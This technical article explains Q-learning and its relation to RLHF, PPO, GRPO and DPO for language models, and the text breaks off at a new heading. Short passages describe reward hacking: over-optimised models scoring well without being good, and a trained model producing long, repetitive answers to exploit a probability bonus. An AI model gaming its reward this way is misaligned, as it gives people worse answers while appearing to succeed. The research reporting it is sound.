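# Q-learning as a method for improving the behaviour of large language models

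## Q-learning, and text generation as a series of decisions

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions instead of from correct examples. The program estimates how much reward will eventually follow each possible action in each situation, and it favours the actions with the highest estimates. Chris Watkins presented the method in a 1989 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, and it became widely known in the 2010s through programs that learned to play video games from the screen image. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token counts as an action, writing an answer is a long series of decisions, and Q-learning can in principle train a model to make them better.

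Developers have mostly used policy gradients, a different family of methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sorted the literature by method in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and found that policy gradients had been studied extensively, while value-based methods, the family that includes Q-learning, were largely unexplored for language models. Both families use the same basic terms.

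### States, actions and values

A *state* is the situation in which the program has to choose, an *action* is one of its options, and a *reward* is a number that arrives after the action. The *return* from step t onwards adds up the rewards still to come:

G = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards; when γ = 1, all rewards count equally. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process.

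The value function V_π(s) is the expected return from state s if the program follows policy π. The Q-value Q_π(s, a) is the expected return if the program takes action a in state s and follows π after that. The *advantage*, A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average. Suppose a state offers one action that leads to a return of 1 and another that leads to 0, and the policy picks the better one three times in four. The state's value is then 0.75, and the two actions have advantages of +0.25 and −0.75.

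Q-learning aims at one particular set of Q-values, those of a program that acts as well as possible from the next step on. Written without the subscript, they satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and E averages over any randomness in the reward and the next state. A program with these Q-values would need nothing else to act well, since it could take the action with the highest value. Watkins and Dayan (1992) point out in *Q-Learning* that several policies may tie for best, but the optimal Q-values are unique.

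### Watkins's update rule

In the 1960s, mathematicians could already compute such values using dynamic programming, provided they knew every probability and reward in advance. In the web memoir *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls finding the technique in a 1962 textbook in a company library, while looking for a theory to explain a learning algorithm by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson. The textbook's calculations did not look like learning. Watkins asked what an animal living inside such a process could do if it did not know the structure of the process and saw only one state, one choice and one reward at a time.

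The answer was to correct a single estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the brackets, the reward just received and the highest estimate available at the next state, add up to the *target*. The full bracket is the gap between the target and the old estimate, and the step size α sets how much of that gap the update closes. When the episode (one complete attempt) has ended, there is no next state, so the target is just r. Otherwise, the target includes another estimate, which may itself be wrong. Updating one estimate towards another is called *bootstrapping*.

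As an example of the rule, suppose a prompt asks for a two-word thank-you note. The model writes "Many" and then either "thanks", which earns a reward of 1, or "regrets", which earns 0. Each word counts as one token, all Q-values start at 0, α is 0.5, and γ is 1. Within each episode, the update for "Many" comes before the update for the second word. The model happens to write "thanks" in the first three episodes and "regrets" in the fourth.

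| Episode | Text | Q of "Many" | Q of "thanks" after "Many" | Q of "regrets" after "Many" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many thanks | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Many thanks | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | Many thanks | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 4 | Many regrets | 0.6875 | 0.875 | 0 |

In the first episode, "Many" earns no reward and leads to a state where both estimates are still 0, so its value stays at 0. The reward changes only the value of "thanks", which moves halfway from 0 to 1, to 0.5. In the second episode, that 0.5 is the target for "Many", whose value moves halfway there, to 0.25. In the third episode, the value of "Many" rises to 0.5.

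The value of "Many" rises in the fourth episode even though the episode earns no reward. The target for "Many" is the larger of the two estimates at the next state, 0.875 for "thanks" and 0 for "regrets", regardless of which word the model writes next. The new value is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.875 − 0.5) = 0.6875. "Many" was a good start, and the update does not lower its value for the failure that came afterwards.

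Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, differs only in that its target uses the action the program actually took next. It would produce the same first three values for "Many" and then drop to 0.25, because the next target would be 0. Sarsa estimates how well the current policy will do, while Q-learning estimates how well the best policy would do, regardless of which policy chooses the actions.

This makes *off-policy learning* possible, which means learning from text that a different or earlier version of the model produced. The model can still learn the value of a good beginning from an old transcript that ends badly, as long as another transcript contains a better ending. In the extreme case, *offline learning*, the program learns from a fixed dataset and generates no new text during training. Watkins and Dayan already noted that replaying the same episodes endlessly amounts to finding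 the best actions for the observed sample of the world, which may differ from the world itself.

With more episodes, the estimate for "Many" will rise towards 1, the return when the best word follows, but a model that still writes "regrets" a quarter of the time will average only 0.75. The estimate for "Many" also depends on the estimate for "thanks" being sound, because taking the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high by chance and pass them back to earlier words.

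Credit for a reward also spreads slowly to earlier tokens. It took two episodes for any credit to reach "Many", and with updates in reading order, it would take a thousand to reach the first token of a thousand-token answer. Watkins shows the same slow spread in a teaching example, a grid of 500 by 500 squares in which value moves outward from a target. Updating from the last token backwards would carry some credit to the first token in one pass, though at α = 0.5 the amount would halve at every token.

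### When the method is sure to work

The 1989 thesis sketched a proof that the estimates converge to the right values. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, wrote to Watkins that the sketch did not show convergence with probability 1, and their joint 1992 paper fixed this. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. The program must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each pair, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, so that the steps shrink slowly enough to correct early mistakes and fast enough to average out noise.

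The thank-you note example breaks the condition on step sizes, since α stays at 0.5. That does no harm there, because the example has no randomness to average out. Watkins and Dayan proved the main theorem for γ below 1 and sketched an extension to γ = 1 for processes that are certain to end. The extension covers text generation, which stops at an end marker or a length limit.

The main obstacle is the size of the table. Yang and colleagues report that Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁵¹ different ten-token answers. No program could store a table that large, let alone visit each entry repeatedly. A neural network has to replace the table and estimate the value of new texts from similar ones in its training. The convergence theorem does not cover this case, and Watkins had already shown in the thesis that Q-learning may fail to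 converge without a table.

### The deep Q-network

Combining Q-learning with neural networks had a poor reputation for two decades because researchers had shown that the estimates could diverge. Work at DeepMind, a London laboratory, changed this. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks to play seven Atari games from screen images and scores, using the same architecture and settings for every game. Their method beat earlier methods on six games and a human expert on three.

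Mnih and colleagues relied mainly on a *replay buffer*, which stored the latest million frames of experience. At each step the program updated on a small random batch from the buffer instead of on the frame it had just seen. This let the program reuse each experience in many updates, and random sampling kept it from learning from a run of very similar frames. Mixing in old behaviour also prevented a feedback loop, in which a program that currently favours moving left collects data mostly from the left of the screen. Since most of the stored frames came from earlier versions of the network, the method had to learn off-policy, and Mnih and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing Q-learning.

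In 2015, DeepMind reported a later version that added a *target network*, a copy of the network used to compute the maximum in the target. The program keeps this copy fixed for a while, then refreshes it. Without the copy, every update to the estimate also changes the target, and each can push the other higher. The 2015 program played 49 Atari games at about the level of a professional games tester.

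Mnih and colleagues gave their network one output per action, a design that matters for language models. A single pass produced all the Q-values of a state, whereas a network that took a state and one action as input would need a separate pass for each action. Their games had between 4 and 18 actions.

### Policy gradients

A policy gradient method skips the step of deriving behaviour from Q-values. The network's output is the policy itself, and training raises the probability of actions that led to more return than expected and lowers the others. In the form that Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, give, the policy's parameters θ move in the direction

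E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (Rₜ − b(sₜ)) ]

where ∇ log π points towards making the action more likely, Rₜ is the return that followed it, and b is a *baseline*, the return one would have expected in that state. The baseline leaves the average direction unchanged and reduces the noise. If a separately trained network, or an added output, supplies it, that network is a *critic*.

In the same four thank-you notes, the fourth episode's return is 0.75 below a baseline of 0.75, so a policy gradient lowers the probability of both its tokens, "Many" and "regrets". Q-learning, by contrast, raised its estimate of "Many" on the same evidence. The policy gradient's updates to "Many" are correct only on average, over enough episodes for the good endings to outweigh the bad one.

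The policy gradient uses returns that actually occurred, so an error in one estimate cannot spread to others through a chain of targets. However, its estimates are noisy, and it needs fresh data. The average E is taken over text from the current policy, so text from an earlier policy gives the wrong update direction unless the method corrects for the difference.

### Text as a decision process

For a language model, the state is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the model's probability distribution over the next token. Appending the chosen token to the current state gives the next state, so the transition is deterministic and all the randomness comes from the policy. An episode is one complete answer.

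Because the next state is certain, the average E drops out of the Bellman equation. If a token also earns no immediate reward and γ is 1, the equation becomes Q(s, a) = V(s′), where V(s′) is the value of s′ assuming the best continuation. The Q-value of a token is then the value of the text with that token added. A critic that scores partial texts could therefore rank candidate tokens too, but it would have to process each extended text separately, whereas a Q-network scores all the candidates in one pass.

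Reward usually arrives only at the end of an answer. It may come from a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, from a network trained on human judgements, or from another language model acting as a judge. Some developers also score intermediate steps, which gives a denser signal but requires defining or learning what a good step is. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. A lower value would strongly favour short answers. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of an answer is worth 0.37 at the first token if the answer is 100 tokens long, and less than 0.01 if it is 500 tokens long.

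Liu and colleagues attribute the small role of value-based methods to the size of the action space, which makes it infeasible to build a table or network that evaluates every possible output. This explanation is right for whole answers but less convincing for single tokens, because a language model already computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary at each step. The deep Q-network likewise outputs one number per action, though the language model outputs several thousand times as many. Soft Q-learning, a smoothed variant of Q-learning, connects such scores directly to Q-values, although whether those values can be made accurate is a separate and harder question.

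In a conversation, the state after the model finishes its turn includes a reply that somebody else wrote. Tools also add outside text to the next state. Yang and colleagues describe systems that write commands to call a search engine or run code as ordinary tokens, but the results come from outside the model. The next state is then partly random, so the average in the Bellman equation matters again. Suppose a booking assistant asks for the traveller's dates. If eight users in ten reply and end up with a booking worth 1, and the others leave, the question has a Q-value of 0.8. Q-learning takes the maximum over what the model might write and the average over what the user might do, and with a fixed α the estimate would keep fluctuating around 0.8.

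In long exchanges, designers also have to decide what counts as an action. They can treat a whole message as a single action, which means credit has to pass back through far fewer steps, but the number of options at each step is enormous. The state also grows with every turn. Some systems replace older turns with a summary, which makes the value estimates less accurate if the summary leaves out relevant information.

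### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though few can write a formula for a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such comparisons into a reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which set the standard pattern for RLHF.

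OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They first wrote model answers to prompts, and the company trained GPT-3, its language model of the time, to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to give one number r(x, y) to a prompt x and answer y by minimising

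−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the answer that the contractor preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The difference between two rewards thus stands for the odds that a person will prefer one answer to the other: a lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model was learning from a noisy signal.

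In the last stage the model wrote answers to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a policy gradient method called *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) adjusted the language model. PPO compares the new probability of each token with the probability it had when the model wrote the answer. Calling that ratio ρ and the estimated advantage A, it maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

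The clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by much in one round. With ε at 0.2, if a token that had a probability of 0.10 turned out well, raising its probability above 0.12 doesn't improve the objective any further. This lets PPO take several steps on the same batch of answers, though it still reuses data much less than a replay buffer that keeps a million frames.

The reward also includes a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving away from the *reference model*, π_ref, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For each token, β log(π / π_ref) is subtracted from the reward, so a token whose probability has doubled lowers the reward by 0.69β. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a model trained too heavily to maximise the reward model's score learns to produce answers that score well without being good. People preferred the largest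 InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had the same size, in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

The paper describes its task as a "bandit", a problem with a single decision. The model receives a prompt, gives a whole response and receives a reward, and the episode ends. Yet parts of the training work token by token, since the KL penalty applies to each token and PPO used a critic, initialised as a copy of the reward model, to evaluate partial responses. Whether the response is treated as one decision or many makes little difference for a policy gradient, but it matters a great deal for Q-learning, because a single-step problem has no next state and so gives Q-learning no maximum to take and nothing to bootstrap from. The critic does not make PPO a form of Q-learning, because it estimates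 V for the current policy and serves as a baseline, and the model does not use it to choose tokens.

### GRPO and verifiable rewards

The critic is expensive. It is typically about as large as the language model, and it has to predict, at every token, a score that arrives only after the last one. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed it. Their method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the same question, 64 in their experiments, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

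Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in the answer receives that same number. The rest resembles PPO, clipping included, except that the KL penalty moves out of the reward and into the training objective. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, none has an advantage and the group teaches the model nothing.

The rewards in *DeepSeekMath* still came from a trained reward model, though that model had learned from checks of the final answers. Later work often drops the reward model and uses a *verifiable reward*, which is computed directly by checking, for example, whether the final number is correct or whether a program passes its tests. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made this approach popular. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematics with tools,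 takes its reward from a rule-based verifier and omits the KL penalty from the training objective. Human feedback is still used alongside verifiable rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes current practice as instruction tuning, followed by training on preferences and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, with preferences mainly shaping style and qualities that are hard to quantify.

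Without a critic to value individual tokens, basic GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the four thank-you notes form one group, their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each good note has an advantage of about 0.58 and the bad one about −1.73. "Many" occurs in all four, so its three increases and one decrease cancel, while "thanks" becomes more likely and "regrets" less likely. This result is sensible, but it depends on the answers sharing their first word. Long solutions to a mathematics problem usually diverge within a few tokens. When one of them goes wrong only in its last line, GRPO gives the correct lines before it the same negative advantage as the mistake. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant that scores each step of the reasoning and credits a token with the scores of the steps that end at or after it, but this brings back a trained network to do the scoring. Accurate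 Q-values would distinguish the correct tokens from the mistake, as they did for "Many" in the fourth episode.

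## Theory: the Q-function inside reinforcement learning from human feedback

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO, a policy gradient method that does not compute Q-values. However, the objective that PPO maximises has an exact solution whose formula contains a Q-function. This is the Q-function used in soft Q-learning, the variant of Q-learning that replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth function.

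### From the objective to the soft Bellman equation

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest value of

J(π) = E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − β log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ) ) ]

where the average runs over prompts and over answers that π itself writes. Averaged in this way, the log ratio is the KL divergence of π from the reference model, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

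Consider first a state in which the model has one token left to write, and let Q(a) be the reward for token a. The policy has to maximise

Σₐ π(a) [ Q(a) − β log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) ]

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, propose a solution and then check it:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp( Q(a)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σₐ π_ref(a) exp( Q(a)/β )

Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = β log( π*(a) / π_ref(a) ) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

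β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π = π*. The proposed policy is therefore optimal, and the highest value any policy can achieve in this state, after subtracting the penalty, is β log Z.

For a longer answer, the same calculation works backwards from the last token. The token before it has a Q-value equal to its own reward plus the value of the state it leads to, so choosing that token is again a one-token problem. In general:

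V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a | s) exp( Q(s, a)/β )

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β )

Substituting the first line's expression for V(s′) into the second gives the *soft Bellman equation*. V is zero once the answer has ended. If a user or a tool adds text, V(s′) becomes an average of V over the possible next states. Q(s, a) includes the penalties for all later tokens but not the penalty for a itself.

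Suppose the reference model gives two possible last tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their Q-values are 0 and 1. The best policy then depends on β:

| β | First token | Second token | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 0.84 |

At β = 0.5, the odds of the second token rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. The last column is the average reward minus the penalty. At β = 0.5, the average reward is 0.65 and the penalty is 0.24, which leaves 0.41. Soft Q-learning passes this 0.41 back to the previous token, whereas ordinary Q-learning would pass back the maximum, 1.

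As β shrinks towards zero, V approaches the maximum, so *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) treats standard Q-learning as the zero-temperature limit of the soft version. As β grows, V approaches 0.2, the average under the reference model. The penalty also limits how far reward can move the policy. A token with a reference probability of one in a million becomes as likely as one with a reference probability close to 1 only if its Q-value is about 13.8β higher. At β = 0.1, that difference is more than the whole reward for a correct answer.

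Multiplying a base distribution by the exponential of a score is a common construction in machine learning. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, class it as a residual energy-based model and count KL-regularised policies among its uses. The usual obstacle is computing the normalising constant Z, which for whole answers is a sum over every possible text that no computer can evaluate. For single tokens, Z has only one term per vocabulary entry, and a language model already computes a sum of that size at every step. The hard part is then computing Q, which has to account for everything that could follow the token.

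### Logits as Q-values

A language model converts its logits ℓ into probabilities with the *softmax* function, π(a | s) = exp ℓ(s, a) / Σ exp ℓ(s, a′). The best policy has the same form if

ℓ(s, a) = Q(s, a)/β + log π_ref(a | s)

In the example at β = 0.5, these logits are −0.22 and 0.39. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, describe two equivalent ways to define the Q-values. The first keeps the original reward and uses its Q-values to reweight the reference model, as above. The second adds β log π_ref to each token's reward, so that the Q-values are the logits multiplied by β. The second is more convenient for generating text because, as Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) point out in *ShiQ*, the first would require running the reference model alongside the trained one for every token.

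The match is incomplete, however. Adding the same number c(s) to every logit in a state multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. The probabilities therefore determine the differences between the tokens' logits in a state but not their overall level, which bootstrapping passes from each token to the previous one.

With v(s) = log Σ exp ℓ(s, a), the soft Bellman equation for the logits is

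β ℓ(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + β v(s′)

A shift adds βc(s) to the left side of the Bellman equation and βc(s′) to the right. If the two shifts differ, the Bellman residual changes even though the model writes the same text. Next-token training depends only on the probabilities, so it does nothing to make the shifts equal.

Clavier and colleagues show the consequence by setting every reward to zero. The reference model is then already the best policy, and a policy gradient would on average leave it unchanged. The Bellman residual at each token, computed from the reference model's logits, is still β(v(s′) − v(s)). If v is 3 in one state and 5 in the next, the residual at β = 0.5 is 1, as large as the reward for a correct answer in many training setups. Training would change the network to remove this residual, even though this cannot increase the reward and might make the policy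 worse.

Two repairs follow from the algebra. ShiQ measures the logits and v relative to the reference model, so the residual is zero at the start of training when there is no reward. TBRM, the method of Yuan and colleagues, squares one residual for the whole answer, so the shifts between tokens cancel. A zero residual guarantees the best policy only under a coverage condition. For the token-level losses that Clavier and colleagues analyse, the dataset must cover every answer the reference model could write, which no real dataset does.

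### The Q-function in a DPO-trained model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It minimises

−log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

This is the loss that OpenAI used for its reward model, with a log ratio in place of each reward. The original derivation treats a whole answer as one action. The formula for π* then gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). Since Z depends only on the prompt, it cancels when the loss subtracts one answer's reward from the other's.

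A model that picks whole answers has no next state, so this derivation involves no Q-learning. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, rederive the same loss token by token. Combining the second and third lines of the soft solution gives, for each token,

β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Over a complete answer, each V(s′) cancels the V(s) of the next token, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both answers have the same prompt, so its value drops out of the comparison. DPO is therefore also a correct loss for the token-level problem, and if a model fits the preferences perfectly, its logits are optimal soft Q-values for the reward behind those preferences.

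The argument holds only if the probability that people prefer one answer follows a logistic curve in the difference between the answers' total rewards, and both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end. Each token must also fully determine the next state, or the values no longer cancel. For example, the booking assistant's question had a Q-value of 0.8, an average over a next state worth 1 if the user replies and 0 if not. The log ratio of the question's last token adds that average to the sum, while the rest of the sum subtracts the actual value. This leaves −0.2 if the user replies and +0.8 if not, a difference that does not depend on any token the model chose. Rafailov and colleagues suggest multi-turn conversation as a promising extension, but their proof does not cover it as it stands. In practice, preference data is also limited and optimisation is imperfect, so the Q-values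 are estimates.

Even a perfect fit to the preferences does not determine each token's reward. *Reward shaping* adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each token's reward, where Φ is any function that is zero at the end of the answer. This moves reward between tokens without changing the preferences or the best policy. Φ corresponds to the constant that can be added to every logit in a state without changing the policy. A DPO-trained model can therefore rank the next tokens in a given state, but its log ratios do not measure how promising that state is.

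The experiments in the paper used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. In one example, Rafailov and colleagues altered a correct summary of a post about a job interview, changing the offer from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a "management position". The log ratios changed mainly at the wrong words, although the model had only seen preferences between whole answers. Any competent model would assign a contradiction low probability, so dividing by π_ref is needed to isolate what preference training added. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that this is a qualitative check on a few examples.

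They also tried beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step instead of one. If the logits are Q-values, this amounts to searching for high reward. Five beams raised the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10–15% on 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as judge. More beams produced much longer summaries and lower win rates. This is consistent with the Q-values being useful for a shallow search but containing errors that a wider search exploits.

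DPO is not Q-learning in the algorithmic sense, because it never updates one estimate towards another. Its values can also fall during training. The log ratio, averaged over text from the reference model, equals minus a KL divergence, so this average must fall as the model moves away from the reference. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers before running DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of those answers.

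### When policy gradients and soft Q-learning coincide

DPO connects the two approaches through their solution. Schulman and colleagues connect them through the updates made during training. They start with a network Q_θ and derive both a value and a policy from it using the soft formulas, so that

Q_θ(s, a) = V_θ(s) + β log( π_θ(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

Soft Q-learning minimises ½(Q_θ(s, a) − y)², where the target y is a reward plus a later value, held fixed during the update. Because Q_θ is a sum of two parts, its gradient also has two parts: one changes the policy and the other changes the value. After multiplying out and averaging over actions from π_θ, the result is

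gradient of the Q-learning loss = −β × (policy gradient) + (gradient of the squared error in V)

A training step moves against the gradient of the loss, so the minus sign makes the step follow the policy gradient. The second term trains V_θ as a critic. The full update is that of a policy gradient method with a critic and a KL penalty.

In the soft version, Q-learning and Sarsa are the same on average, because the policy that is best for the current Q-values is itself random and the program can follow it. V(s) is then both the soft maximum and the current policy's average return minus the penalty, as in the earlier example, where 0.65 minus 0.24 equalled 0.41.

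The opposite updates to "Many" after the fourth thank-you note are consistent with the theorem. The proof concerns expected updates, so updates from single samples can differ. It also compares methods that use the same number of steps before relying on an estimate, whereas in the example the policy gradient used the full return and Q-learning used a hard maximum after one step.

The other conditions restrict the result more. The return must include the KL penalty, so that each token's return reflects the later penalties it leads to. With β = 0, the formula that turns Q-values into a policy no longer works, so the theorem does not cover training that omits the penalty, as some work on mathematics does. It also does not cover PPO's clipping or GRPO's group average, because the derivation does not include them. Most importantly, the actions must come from the current policy. The equivalence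 therefore does not cover reusing text that took a lot of compute to generate, which is the main practical attraction of Q-learning for language models.

The theorem also sets the weight on the critic's error to 1/β relative to the policy gradient. Schulman and colleagues tested this on Atari games with β = 0.01, which gives a weight of 100, compared with their usual 0.5. Training at that weight was unstable for both methods. Once they rescaled the terms to the usual ratio, Q-learning closely followed the learning curves of the policy gradient method. The two methods are therefore equivalent in practice only with a rescaling that plain soft Q-learning would not include.

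Replacing the KL penalty against a uniform policy with an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness, changes the return only by a fixed amount per step. In a separate Atari test, however, the entropy version did slightly better than the standard deep Q-network and the KL version did worse, possibly because a constant positive reward encourages longer episodes. For a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the same constant would be about 11.8β per token, so a long answer could earn more from its length than from being correct.

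### The reward implied by next-token training

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go further than the results on DPO. They argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model, which could make the separate reward model of RLHF unnecessary. Their argument uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it optimal. One version chooses Q to maximise, over all tokens in the training text,

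Σ [ Q(s, a) − log Σ exp Q(s, a′) ]

with the strength of the entropy bonus set to 1. The expression in brackets is the log-probability of token a under a softmax of Q, so this is exactly the objective of next-token prediction, and a trained model's logits are its solution. The soft Bellman equation then yields what Li and colleagues call the *endogenous reward*:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

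The values cancel over a complete answer, as before, leaving log π(y | x) + V(x). Since V(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, the endogenous reward is higher for whichever of two answers to the same prompt is more probable under the model.

The algebra is correct, but it holds for any network with a softmax output. Rafailov and colleagues had already noted that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. Even a network with random weights is optimal for a reward that is higher for the random text it produces. Pretraining changes this reward into a measure of how typical a text is of the training data. If 70% of the relevant documents repeat a popular error and 30% have the correct fact, a model that has learned these frequencies gives the error a higher reward, by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Summing log-probabilities also favours short answers. At an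 average probability of 0.5 per token, ten tokens score about −7 and a hundred score about −69.

To get from typical to good, Li and colleagues assume that the data was written by an expert whose behaviour is optimal, apart from some randomness, for the reward of interest. This is hard to believe of web text. It is more plausible for supervised fine-tuning, where people write answers as examples of good work, and *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar equivalence for that stage. Both equivalences concern a simplified form of inverse soft Q-learning. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) formulates the fuller method as next-token training plus a temporal-difference term, which links the values of successive states.

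Perfect knowledge of the expert would not reveal the original reward either. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) aims to recover only a shaped version of it. *LC-ERD* (2026) claims that softmax normalisation removes the ambiguity and makes the recovered reward unique. This looks mistaken, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Choosing the smallest reward that fits, as *LC-ERD* does, is a convention and does not show what the writers valued.

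Training on the endogenous reward makes a model more confident in what it already prefers. With the earlier reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their logarithms as the reward, and β = 1, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives the best policy, 0.94 and 0.06. If the second token was the correct one, training has made the model worse. Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap to the expert that grows with the square of the answer's length before such training and linearly with the length after it. But a lower upper bound does not guarantee a smaller gap, and both bounds depend on the worst mismatch in log-probability over all states and tokens, which may be very large for unusual text.

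More confidence can still help a model whose most probable answer tends to be right. On RM-Bench, where a reward model picks the better of two answers, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2%, against 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models. It scored 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where guessing would give 50%. Because the model had already been through instruction training, the result does not isolate what pretraining contributes. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. This experiment compared the trained model only with the original, not with one trained on a reward for correct answers.

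Optimising probability can also make answers much worse. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with a program that checks formal constraints, such as using required words. They added a bonus for answers that the reference model found probable given the request alone. The average log-probability per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while a language model's rating of the answers fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10. Answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

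Unlike the endogenous reward, this bonus was averaged over tokens, and the averaging removed the preference for short answers. The constraint checker also caused much of the damage, since ratings fell to 2.16 without any bonus. The bonus failed to prevent the decline and added a new way to score well. When Yoon and colleagues instead rewarded probabilities within a normal range and gave no reward above it, the rating stayed at 4.01. Probability was a useful sign there that an answer was still normal text, but maximising it was harmful. Li and colleagues also warn that a model could reinforce its own biases and factual errors, and they suggest periodic corrections from people or rules.

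### Where the reward comes from and how to optimise it

In RLHF, the reward comes from people's comparisons of answers. Q-learning can optimise a reward from any source, so a developer can choose the reward and the optimisation method separately. InstructGPT combined human preferences with PPO, and DeepSeek-R1 combined verifiable rewards with GRPO. KLQ and ShiQ apply forms of Q-learning to preference-based rewards, and TBRM applies one to verifiable rewards. DPO merges the two choices because its preference data serve as both the reward and the training signal. For a given reward and KL penalty, all these methods have the same ideal policy, so if one does better in an experiment, it must have come closer to that policy with limited data and computing power, or used a different reward.

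## Theory: why Q-values come out too high or unstable

Q-learning can come close to the ideal policy only if it learns accurate Q-values. A common objection is that the method is impractical even with accurate values. Roitman (2026) writes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that developers use policy gradients because computing a maximum over as many as 128,000 tokens at every position is intractable.

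### The size of the vocabulary

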